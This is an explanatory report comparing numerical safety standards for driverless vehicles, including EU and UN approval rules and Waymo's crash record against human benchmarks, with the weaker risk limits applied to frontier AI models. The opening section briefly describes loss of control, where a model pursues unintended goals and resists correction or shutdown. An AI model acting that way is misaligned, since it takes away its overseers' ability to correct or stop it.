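# Safety Standards for Self-Driving Cars and Tolerance of Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI Models

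## The two standards and the terms needed to compare them

Self-driving cars and frontier AI models are both machine-learning technologies that could kill people, but society holds them to different standards. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather, with no human ready to take over. Regulators, companies and passengers compare it with a human driver, and in many places an authority can refuse it a permit or take it off the road after a crash. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developer may release it without stating any maximum probability that it will contribute to a catastrophe.

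A catastrophe is a single event, or a linked series of events, that kills many people or does damage on a comparable scale. Legal definitions set different thresholds. Discussion of frontier models centres on a few routes to such an event. A model could help someone who lacks the skill to make a biological or chemical weapon. It could find and exploit software flaws in a cyberattack on hospitals, banks or a power grid. It could also pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it or shut it down, which researchers call loss of control.

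### What a statement of risk contains

Engineers in the older safety-critical industries state a risk as the severity of a harm and its likelihood. Applying a limit on that risk also requires a unit of exposure, such as a mile, an hour or a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

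The aviation limit is 100,000 times smaller than the upper nuclear one, but it applies to an hour of flight rather than a year. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would, at its limit, have three chances in a million of such a failure each year, which falls between the two nuclear figures. The comparison is still incomplete, because the aviation number refers to the loss of an aircraft with perhaps 200 people aboard and the nuclear number to a death.

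Frontier developers rarely write limits in this form. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on who is trying to cause it and what defences they meet. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, gives an example of a possible direct limit, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This limit has a severity and a likelihood but no unit of exposure, so a regulator would have to choose whether the Y points apply to one year or to the model's lifetime. The paper nonetheless advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

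### Road deaths per mile, per kilometre and per person

For driving, the estimates are good. The reference rate, meaning the observed frequency of harm without the new technology, comes in the United States from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the year's deaths at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. Only 2014, at 1.08, had a lower rate. The count takes in anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public road, pedestrians and cyclists included, so the rate measures the deaths that come with a mile of driving and not the danger to the person at the wheel. A newer release, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02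 against 1.05 in the same months of 2025. (The second half of the year is usually worse, so 1.02 should not be set beside the full-year 1.10.)

Road crashes killed 19,350 people in the European Union in 2025, according to the final count in the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026). The best source for deaths per distance travelled is the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that collects national statistics. ETSC's *Ranking EU progress on road safety* (2026) gives an average of 5.4 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres from 2022 to 2024 for the 20 member states with usable data.

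The American figure is per 100 million miles and the European one is per billion kilometres. A mile is 1.609 kilometres, so 5.4 deaths per billion kilometres is 8.7 per billion miles (5.4 × 1.609), or 0.87 per 100 million miles.

| | Period | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | Deaths per billion vehicle-km |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2025 | 1.10 | 6.8 |
| United States | 2022–2024 average | 1.26 | 7.8 |
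| EU, 20 member states | 2022–2024 average | 0.87 | 5.4 |

Over the same three years, the European rate was nearly a third below the American one. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the seven missing countries include Bulgaria and Romania, which have the most road deaths per inhabitant in the EU. Governments also estimate distance travelled in different ways, and some leave out motorcycles.

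Converting to risk per person-year also requires the distance driven per inhabitant, and the conversion can change how countries rank. Hungary and France had almost the same number of road deaths per million inhabitants in 2025, 48 and 49. Yet ETSC puts Hungary at 10.2 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres and France at 5.3. The French drive more, about 9,200 kilometres a year per inhabitant compared with about 5,200 in Hungary. A health ministry might care most about deaths per inhabitant, but distance is the natural unit for automated vehicles because they replace kilometres of human driving.

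The reference rate also varies by place and time. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 it ranged from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so "as safe as a human driver" could be more than three times as strict a standard in one state as in another. The national rate fell by a fifth, from 1.38 in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025. A fleet with a rate of 1.25 would therefore have been safer than the average driver in 2021 but less safe in 2025.

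Frontier developers also use a relative measure, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues found companies comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each company accepts a little more risk than the last release carried, the baseline can drift upward, and the total risk climbs even though each step may look small. Human drivers do not become more dangerous because a robotaxi company launches a new vehicle, so the comparison with them is harder to manipulate.

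### From deaths per mile to the chance of a catastrophe

The risk of a catastrophe can't be measured per mile driven, so the usual way to compare it with road deaths is to multiply the number of people an event would kill by its probability in a year. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 36.6 million people gives an expected toll of about 36,600 deaths a year, roughly that of American roads. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic and are not an estimate of the risk from AI. The road deaths would occur every year, however, while the catastrophic risk would cause no deaths in nearly every year. People who accept catastrophe aversion, the view that one event killing N people is worse than N separate deaths, would not treat the two risks as equal and would demand a lower probability for the single event.

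The total risk a limit allows also depends on whether it applies to each model or to all models together. Suppose a regulator allowed each new frontier model a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. If developers released 20 such models a year and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would contribute to a catastrophe would be about 2 percent for one year's models and 18 percent for ten years' models. A limit per model that sounds strict can therefore permit considerable risk from a decade's models, much as a limit per mile permits more deaths when people drive more miles.

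The bigger difference is in the evidence. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). Setting that chance at 5 percent and *r* at the American average gives an *m* of about 272 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it is safer than the average. A large fleet can cover that distance. By the same reasoning, five years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 45 percent. Any useful figure for frontier models therefore has to come from modelling how the harm would happen, experiments on parts of that sequence of events, and expert judgement.

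### Four senses of "expected to be safer"

The claim that society expects automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers can refer to what the law requires, what regulators ask for in practice, what companies promise or what the public says it wants. The contrast with frontier AI is stronger for some of these than for others.

The contrast between the two standards is weakest in American federal law, which doesn't require manufacturers to prove that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver before deploying it. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which deal mostly with equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and NHTSA acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. Frontier models are in much the same position as robotaxis in this respect. In the EU, the approval rule for driverless vehicles has a numerical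 criterion, while the AI law sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Whether the law demands more of cars than of AI models therefore depends on the jurisdiction.

American regulation is stricter in practice than the statutes suggest. Some states require permits for driverless operation, and an agency that can suspend a permit can ask for more than the law specifies. But how much American regulators actually ask for is open to dispute. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 opinion article by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues that federal and state transport departments had too few people who understood the technology to regulate it well. The article links automotive AI to at least 25 confirmed deaths in the United States. That count covers both automated driving systems and driver-assistance features such as Tesla's Autopilot, which leave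 a human responsible for the driving, so it can't be used as a safety record for driverless cars. The criticism of regulators' expertise is harder to dismiss, and the article extends it to government oversight of AI in general.

Companies have done much to create the expectation. The industry's case for automated driving rests on the promise of fewer deaths, and its advocates have often cited an NHTSA statistic as showing that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, NHTSA itself had warned against that reading, because the driver's error was the last event in a chain of causes that might also include poor lighting or a badly designed road. Removing the driver would not prevent 94 percent of crashes, and programmers make errors too. Still, if a company promises to drive more safely than humans, anyone can check that promise against crash rates. Frontier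 developers promise something vaguer, that they will add safeguards as their models become more capable, and outsiders have no crash rate to check that against. The two industries may differ more in this sense than in the other three.

Surveys tend to find that people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Many people also tell pollsters they want stricter rules for AI. Public opinion may therefore differ less between the two technologies than the rules do, although we can't infer from a wish for stricter rules how much risk people would accept.

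### Which standard should change

If the contrast between the two standards survives these qualifications, at least in some places, governments could tighten the rules for frontier AI, loosen those for automated vehicles, do both, or leave things as they are. Consistency alone cannot settle the choice, because changing either set of rules could remove a mismatch, and some mismatches are justified.

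One possible justification is the substitution argument, which holds that a government should allow a risky technology when it replaces something riskier. Human driving kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. If automated vehicles had a death rate 20 percent lower and replaced all human driving, they would prevent about 7,300 deaths a year, and keeping them off the road until they were nearly perfect would lead to more deaths. That is a reason to loosen the standard for cars, provided they really are 20 percent safer. It is less clear that a similar argument applies to frontier models. They may speed up medical research or help defenders find software flaws before attackers do, but they do not replace an existing activity with a known rate of catastrophe.

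Regulators can hold cars to a numerical safety standard because they can measure the risk. A similar limit for frontier models might be of little use if nobody can check it. But a road agency that makes a mistake can see deaths accumulate and correct its course, whereas the first clear evidence of a mistake about a frontier model could be the catastrophe itself. The developer also cannot always undo a release. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people have copies that it cannot recall.

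## The European approval rule for driverless vehicles and its numerical criterion

Under the European Union's system of type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves, but not private cars that drive themselves wherever their owners like. A footnote gives an acceptable rate of deaths, one per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers don't have to use it.

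### What a manufacturer has to submit

A manufacturer applying for approval submits an information document describing the automated driving system and its operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, times of day) the system can handle. The document also covers how the system responds to faults, which traffic scenarios the manufacturer selected, how uncertain the results are and which acceptance criteria it used. The manufacturer sets these criteria itself, and a system must meet them for its remaining risk to count as acceptable. The manufacturer also signs a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

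The manufacturer may keep its most confidential analysis on its own premises, but it must give inspectors access to it and preserve it for 10 years after production ends. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the procedures it uses to design, test, monitor and correct its vehicles. The certificate is valid for at most three years.

The approval authority makes spot checks on the safety argument rather than redoing this work. It also tests the vehicle on a track and in real traffic, and simulates faults in individual components to see how the system reacts. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval. According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), it must notify authorities of an injury collision without delay, report within a month any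 problem that needs a remedy, and report on the fleet's performance every year.

Some manoeuvres have fixed minimum requirements. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must not hit a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

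*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

where *v* is the difference in speed, *β* the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for a vehicle with belted passengers), *ρ* the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and *τ* the time to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). If the vehicle is closing at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the result is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. No human driver reacts in a tenth of a second. Elsewhere the same regulation assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for approaching traffic, and with that delay the answer would be about 3 seconds. In this manoeuvre, then, the European standard is well above human ability.

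### How the human driver serves as the baseline

The standard for overall risk is lower. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one where the combined risk to occupants and other road users is higher than that from a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. A system exactly as dangerous as human driving would therefore pass, although people often describe the European rule as requiring driverless vehicles to be safer than humans.

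The manufacturer must show that introducing the system will not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A vehicle that prevented many motorway crashes but handled pedestrian crossings worse than people do should therefore fail, even if it reduced risk overall.

The manufacturer must take into account accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art in technology, where such information exists, when it chooses its acceptance criteria. These can lead to different criteria. Accident data include crashes by drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, so a system could be safer than the average driver and still drive worse than a careful one. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a manufacturer could compensate by setting a more ambitious target. They add that people involved in fatal crashes are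 not representative of careful drivers, whether or not they caused the crash.

The guidance pairs each kind of service with a human-driven equivalent: a robotaxi with a taxi, a shuttle with a bus, and a vehicle running between two hubs with a truck. But the manufacturer selects the comparison and estimates the risk of the human-driven service. If no data exist on a comparable service, the manufacturer may rely on expert judgement. This gives it some room to choose an easy comparison, which the authority's engineers would have to detect.

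### Whether the figure binds, and what it means per mile

The binding requirement is the comparison with manual driving. The footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" that "could be considered" when automated vehicles enter the market. The manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable. Ciuffo and colleagues call the footnote "merely one example" of how to use accident data and would also accept fatalities per kilometre or per trip.

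*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the rule without changing the footnote. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h and a duty to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in the vehicle's path. Until now, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU, under an exemption for small series. The European Commission now considers it appropriate to lift that limit, starting with valet parking.

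To compare an hourly figure with per-mile road statistics, we need an average speed. At 30 mph, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 30 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, or 0.33 per 100 million miles. At other speeds, the rate per 100 million miles is 10 divided by the average speed in mph.

| Average speed | Deaths per 100 million miles at 10⁻⁷ per hour | Compared with the US rate (1.10 in 2025) | Compared with the EU rate (0.87 in 2022–2024) |
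|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.00 | 91% | 115% |
| 20 mph | 0.50 | 45% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 0.33 | 30% | 38% |
| 60 mph | 0.17 | 15% | 19% |

At 30 mph the criterion is about three times as strict as the American average and more than twice as strict as the European one. Below 11.5 mph, however, a vehicle could meet the criterion and still kill more people per mile than the average European driver, which matters because many driverless shuttles are slow. The last row probably exaggerates the strictness at high speed, since a vehicle averaging 60 mph must be mostly on motorways, where human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile than on other roads.

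An hourly limit therefore allows a robotaxi that averages 10 mph in a congested city to cause three times as many deaths per mile as one that averages 30 mph. If time spent waiting at the kerb counts as operation, the average speed falls further and the limit per mile becomes even looser.

It is also unclear how the Commission got from accident data to 10⁻⁷. At 50 km/h, the European average of 5.4 deaths per billion kilometres comes to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The Commission may have rounded this to the nearest power of ten, which would explain most of the criterion's apparent extra strictness at ordinary speeds.

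No manufacturer could verify the figure on the road before launch. Its vehicles would have to drive about 30 million hours without a fatality to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, by the formula used earlier for American deaths per mile. That is 900 million miles at 30 mph, and a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each working 10 hours a day, would need five and a half years to drive it.

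Ciuffo and colleagues describe several ways around this. A manufacturer can simulate a large set of scenarios and weight each result by how often the scenario occurs in real traffic. If one kind of cut-in happens once every 10 hours and has a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone, it contributes 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the total allowed. But the guidance warns against merely adding up these contributions, because the remaining danger tends to come from rare and unusual conditions. A company can also replay recorded journeys in simulation to see how new software would have handled them.

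Another method is to split the target among components. Suppose a fatal error occurs only if two sensing systems fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, each system may fail as often as once in 3,200 hours, because the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 1/3,200 squared, or 10⁻⁷. Engineers could then check each system in roughly 9,500 failure-free hours instead of 30 million. But if the failures are not independent, as when heavy fog blinds both a camera and a laser scanner, this calculation greatly underestimates the chance that both fail.

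### Positive risk balance, GAMAB and MEM

Three older criteria help explain the purpose of a rule like the European one. In 2017, the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving set out the positive risk balance, under which licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. If *A* is the expected harm per mile from the automated vehicle and *H* the harm from human driving under the same conditions, the requirement is *A* < *H*.

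GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, is a rail-safety rule that requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one, or *A* ≤ *E*, where *E* is the harm from the existing system. A new vehicle with the same death rate as human drivers passes GAMAB but fails a positive risk balance. The two rules may also use different reference rates. Once a city has a safe robotaxi service, that service arguably becomes the existing system, and a newcomer would have to match it rather than human drivers.

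Kauffmann, Fahrenkrog and colleagues (2022), in *Positive risk balance*, list the European Commission among the bodies that require proof of a positive risk balance before launch. The 2022 regulation's wording is closer to GAMAB, because it prohibits an increase in risk but does not require a reduction.

Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, starts with the lowest natural death rate of any age group rather than with human driving. That rate belongs to older children and young teenagers, and the rule puts it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person-year. A new technology may add at most 5 percent of that, or 10⁻⁵, which is one death a year among 100,000 exposed people. MEM is meant to protect individuals from the accumulated risk of many technologies, so whether a technology meets the limit depends on how much a person uses it. A passenger who spent 100 hours a year in vehicles at the European figure of 10⁻⁷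 per hour would reach the limit exactly, if every death were assigned to passengers.

The criteria can disagree about the same vehicle.

| Case | Positive risk balance | GAMAB | MEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles replace all US driving and have a death rate 20% lower | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A shuttle has 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and each passenger rides 100 miles a year | Fail | Fail | Pass |
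| A new robotaxi has 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles in a city where an automated rival has 0.5, and each passenger rides 1,000 miles a year | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In the first case, the 36,640 American road deaths of 2025 would fall to about 29,300. In a population of about 340 million, that is a risk of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per person-year, almost nine times the MEM limit. Applied strictly, MEM would prohibit a change that saved 7,300 lives a year, because it does not offset the added risk by the risk removed. The shuttle is five times as deadly per mile as the average American driver, but riding it for 100 miles adds only 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ to a passenger's yearly risk, about half the MEM limit. The new robotaxi adds 8 × 10⁻⁶, also under the limit, and is safer than human drivers, but it fails GAMAB if the reference is the city's existing automated service.

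MEM also becomes harder to meet as a technology spreads. Automated vehicles with the same death rate as American drivers would stay within the limit until they accounted for about 9 percent of all miles, and then exceed it, even though no individual car had become more dangerous. Junietz, Steininger and Winner derived acceptable accident rates for automated vehicles from the risks people accept in other fields. They also concluded that the acceptable level varies with the group exposed and the share of vehicles that are automated.

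For vehicles that replace human driving, a comparison with the existing risk seems a better test than minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). MEM makes more sense for a technology that adds a danger without removing one, and some proposals for limits on AI catastrophe start from a similar idea.

### The careful driver in British and UN rules

Britain's benchmark for automated vehicles is a better-than-average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim comes from the criminal law on careless driving, which judges a motorist against what a competent and careful driver would do. The second resembles a positive risk balance for the whole road network.

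A careful and competent driver could be much safer than the average one. Roughly 30 percent of American road deaths in recent years occurred in crashes with a drunk driver. Excluding those deaths would lower the 2025 death rate from 1.10 to about 0.77 per 100 million miles, before adjusting for the miles drunk drivers cover. A fleet with a rate of 0.95 would therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than sober drivers. Sobriety is also only a small part of what a court would mean by "careful and competent."

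Nobody collects crash statistics for careful and competent drivers as a group, so a regulator has to construct the standard some other way. The new UN rules use almost the same phrase and raise the same problem. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the central principle of the January draft is that a system must pose no unreasonable danger and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which proposes an explanation of this provision, would have each manufacturer explain how it determined that level and allowed for national differences. The manufacturer could use a reference driver, for example a model with a set reaction time and braking force, and check that the automated vehicle avoids the crashes the model would avoid.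 Alternatively, it could describe careful behaviour directly, such as slowing down near a school, and show that the vehicle does it.

The UN rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, documented safety case (its argument that the vehicle is safe) and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle forum also has members outside Europe.) This approach suits a technology that engineers build in very different ways, but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. A guidance document should reduce this problem, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) schedules its possible adoption for March 2027.

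The forum approved the rules in June 2026, but the UN Regulation, the version meant for countries with type approval, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules would enter into force roughly one month after approval, which was too early for the UN Regulation.

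### The American position

The forum also drafted a Global Technical Regulation to suit countries without type approval, such as the United States. In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft to inform the American position and to consider how the draft might relate to future domestic rules. The United States supported the UN rules in June, but that support does not by itself create a duty for American manufacturers.

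NHTSA has concentrated on removing obstacles in existing rules. Its researchers examined how 81 federal safety standards apply to unconventional designs, including vehicles with automated driving systems. NHTSA sought views on the results in its *Notice and Request for Comment*. Standards written for human drivers can depend on a vehicle having a driver's seat, mirrors and pedals. Adapting them lets manufacturers build other kinds of vehicle, but doesn't show regulators how well the software drives.

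The agency's 2026 plan to test "behavioral competencies", or specific driving skills, would come closer to answering that question. Examples in the European regulation include following, slowing down or stopping when the vehicle ahead brakes, and giving way when a pedestrian crosses. Like a driving exam, such tests can expose a system that lacks a basic skill, and regulators can run them before a fleet has driven many miles. But a learner who passes a driving exam may still crash often, and a manufacturer can tune its software to the tests. Passing would be evidence of minimum ability but would not establish that the vehicle causes fewer deaths than a human driver.

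### Koopman's case against a net-risk test

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should not make the net number of deaths their main test. His first objection is that nobody can measure the fatality rate accurately early in deployment, when regulators have to decide. The arithmetic above supports this, as does *In use monitoring of AVs*, a British research report from TRL, which concludes that early fleets will drive too little for a direct comparison of event rates with conventional vehicles. Differences in where and when the vehicles drive further complicate the comparison.

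The usual alternative is to count injuries and airbag deployments, which happen far more often than deaths. Waymo's published safety record relies heavily on such comparisons. They provide good evidence much sooner, but applying them to deaths requires assuming that automated vehicles have about the same ratio of fatal to minor crashes as human drivers. A system that avoided nearly all low-speed collisions but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at high speed would look safer than it was.

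Koopman also objects that a lower death total can conceal a transfer of risk. For example, human driving in a city might kill 100 people over some period, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 on foot. If automated vehicles reduced deaths in vehicles to 50 but raised deaths on foot to 30, total deaths would fall by 20 percent, while deaths among pedestrians, who never agreed to ride in the vehicles, would rise by 50 percent. A positive risk balance for the whole city would permit this.

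Defenders of the net test can answer that refusing the vehicles would lead to 20 more deaths overall, and that the 30 people saved in vehicles matter as much as the 10 additional pedestrians killed. This is a serious argument when the only choice is between this fleet and none, but a regulator can usually require the manufacturer to improve pedestrian detection, lower the vehicles' speed or keep them away from busy crossings before granting the permit. The European regulation already points in this direction by testing risk in each scenario and by forbidding manufacturers to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants. But its scenarios describe traffic situations, so they would not necessarily reveal that the extra risk fell on children or on one neighbourhood.

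The third objection concerns negligence. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to 20 years without a crash. Koopman thinks a company should not be able to use a low average death rate to excuse the same conduct by its software. The industry answers that the regulator decides whether the fleet may drive, and the court compensates the victim afterwards. Both can operate at once, so this objection gives little reason to abandon the net test. It does give a reason to add requirements on conduct. The EU regulation requires vehicles to follow the traffic rules of the country they drive in, and the British Act requires them to be able to travel legally as well as safely.

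These additions make Koopman's measurement problem worse. Pedestrians account for a little under a fifth of American road deaths, or about 0.2 per 100 million miles. To show from deaths alone that its automated fleet is no more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers, a company would need about 1.5 billion miles without killing one. The same comparison for the overall death rate would require 272 million miles without any death. A regulator who wants to protect each group separately will have to rely even more on simulation, injury data and tests of particular skills.

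## Waymo's crash record and the human drivers it is measured against

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in several American cities. It is the only American operator that publishes how many miles its cars drive without a person at the wheel. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, so nearly all the public evidence on whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers comes from Waymo.

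Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

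| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, and treat the human rate as exact, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not error from a badly chosen benchmark. The first row has only three Waymo crashes, but 58 were expected at the human rate, and chance can't plausibly explain that gap.

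The reduction is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with an expected 65. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. An early company paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), reported only one case in 6.1 million miles in which Waymo's car struck the vehicle ahead, and that was in a simulation of what would have happened without the safety driver.

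The main peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from federal reports and its mileage from the company's website. The human rates come from police reports and state traffic counts for the same vehicle types, road types and places. At intersections, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower than the human rate (95 percent interval 87 to 99 percent), and its rate of airbag crashes was 91 percent lower (76 to 98 percent). Its overall rate of crashes that caused suspected serious injuries was also significantly lower. None of the 11 crash types studied showed a statistically significant increase. The reduction in intersection injury crashes is still 96 percent now that the mileage is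 nearly five times as large.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo and human drivers face very different crash-reporting rules. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until an amendment in 2025 this included trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph in 41 percent of Waymo's reported crashes. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often fail to report even those. Researchers therefore have to compare outcomes that both sources record, so Waymo concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments.

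The crash rates being compared must also count the same thing. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers.

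Waymo then adjusts for crashes that drivers don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. This is the most debatable adjustment, because the estimate is national and reporting habits vary between cities. Waymo doesn't correct its airbag and serious-injury benchmarks this way. If human drivers report a smaller share of those crashes than Waymo does, Waymo's real advantage on those measures is larger than the published one.

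Location matters even more. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark covers the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages.

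The table below shows how the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would change under other choices. The "careful driver" is a hypothetical driver who has half as many injury crashes as the average driver.

| Benchmark | Expected injury crashes | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 1,024 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
| Crashes instead of crashed vehicles (an error) | 577 | 68% |
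| San Francisco's rate everywhere | 1,820 | 90% |
| Phoenix's rate everywhere | 529 | 65% |
| A careful driver | 512 | 64% |

Waymo's advantage disappears only if we use Phoenix's crash rate everywhere, drop the correction and assume the careful driver. Together, these three choices lower the expected number to 180. But there is no good reason to judge driving in San Francisco by the crash rate in Phoenix.

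The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, addressed the reporting problem by leaving the human figures unchanged and removing automated-vehicle crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 with the automation engaged, IIHS researchers judged 22 percent reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own result.

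The 68 percent reduction depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report. If they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 36 percent. Results also varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than Waymo's figure of 90 percent for injuries there. One possible reason is that the city's police record relatively few minor crashes.

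*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish their miles. Its results agree with the fall in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Kusano and colleagues found, but comparing the mix of crash types can't establish whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

### Average, sober and attentive drivers

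Waymo compares itself with everyone who drives in its cities, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that this is too low a standard. Waymo says it uses this comparison because it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that exists today. This is the right comparison for judging a positive risk balance, but not for the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

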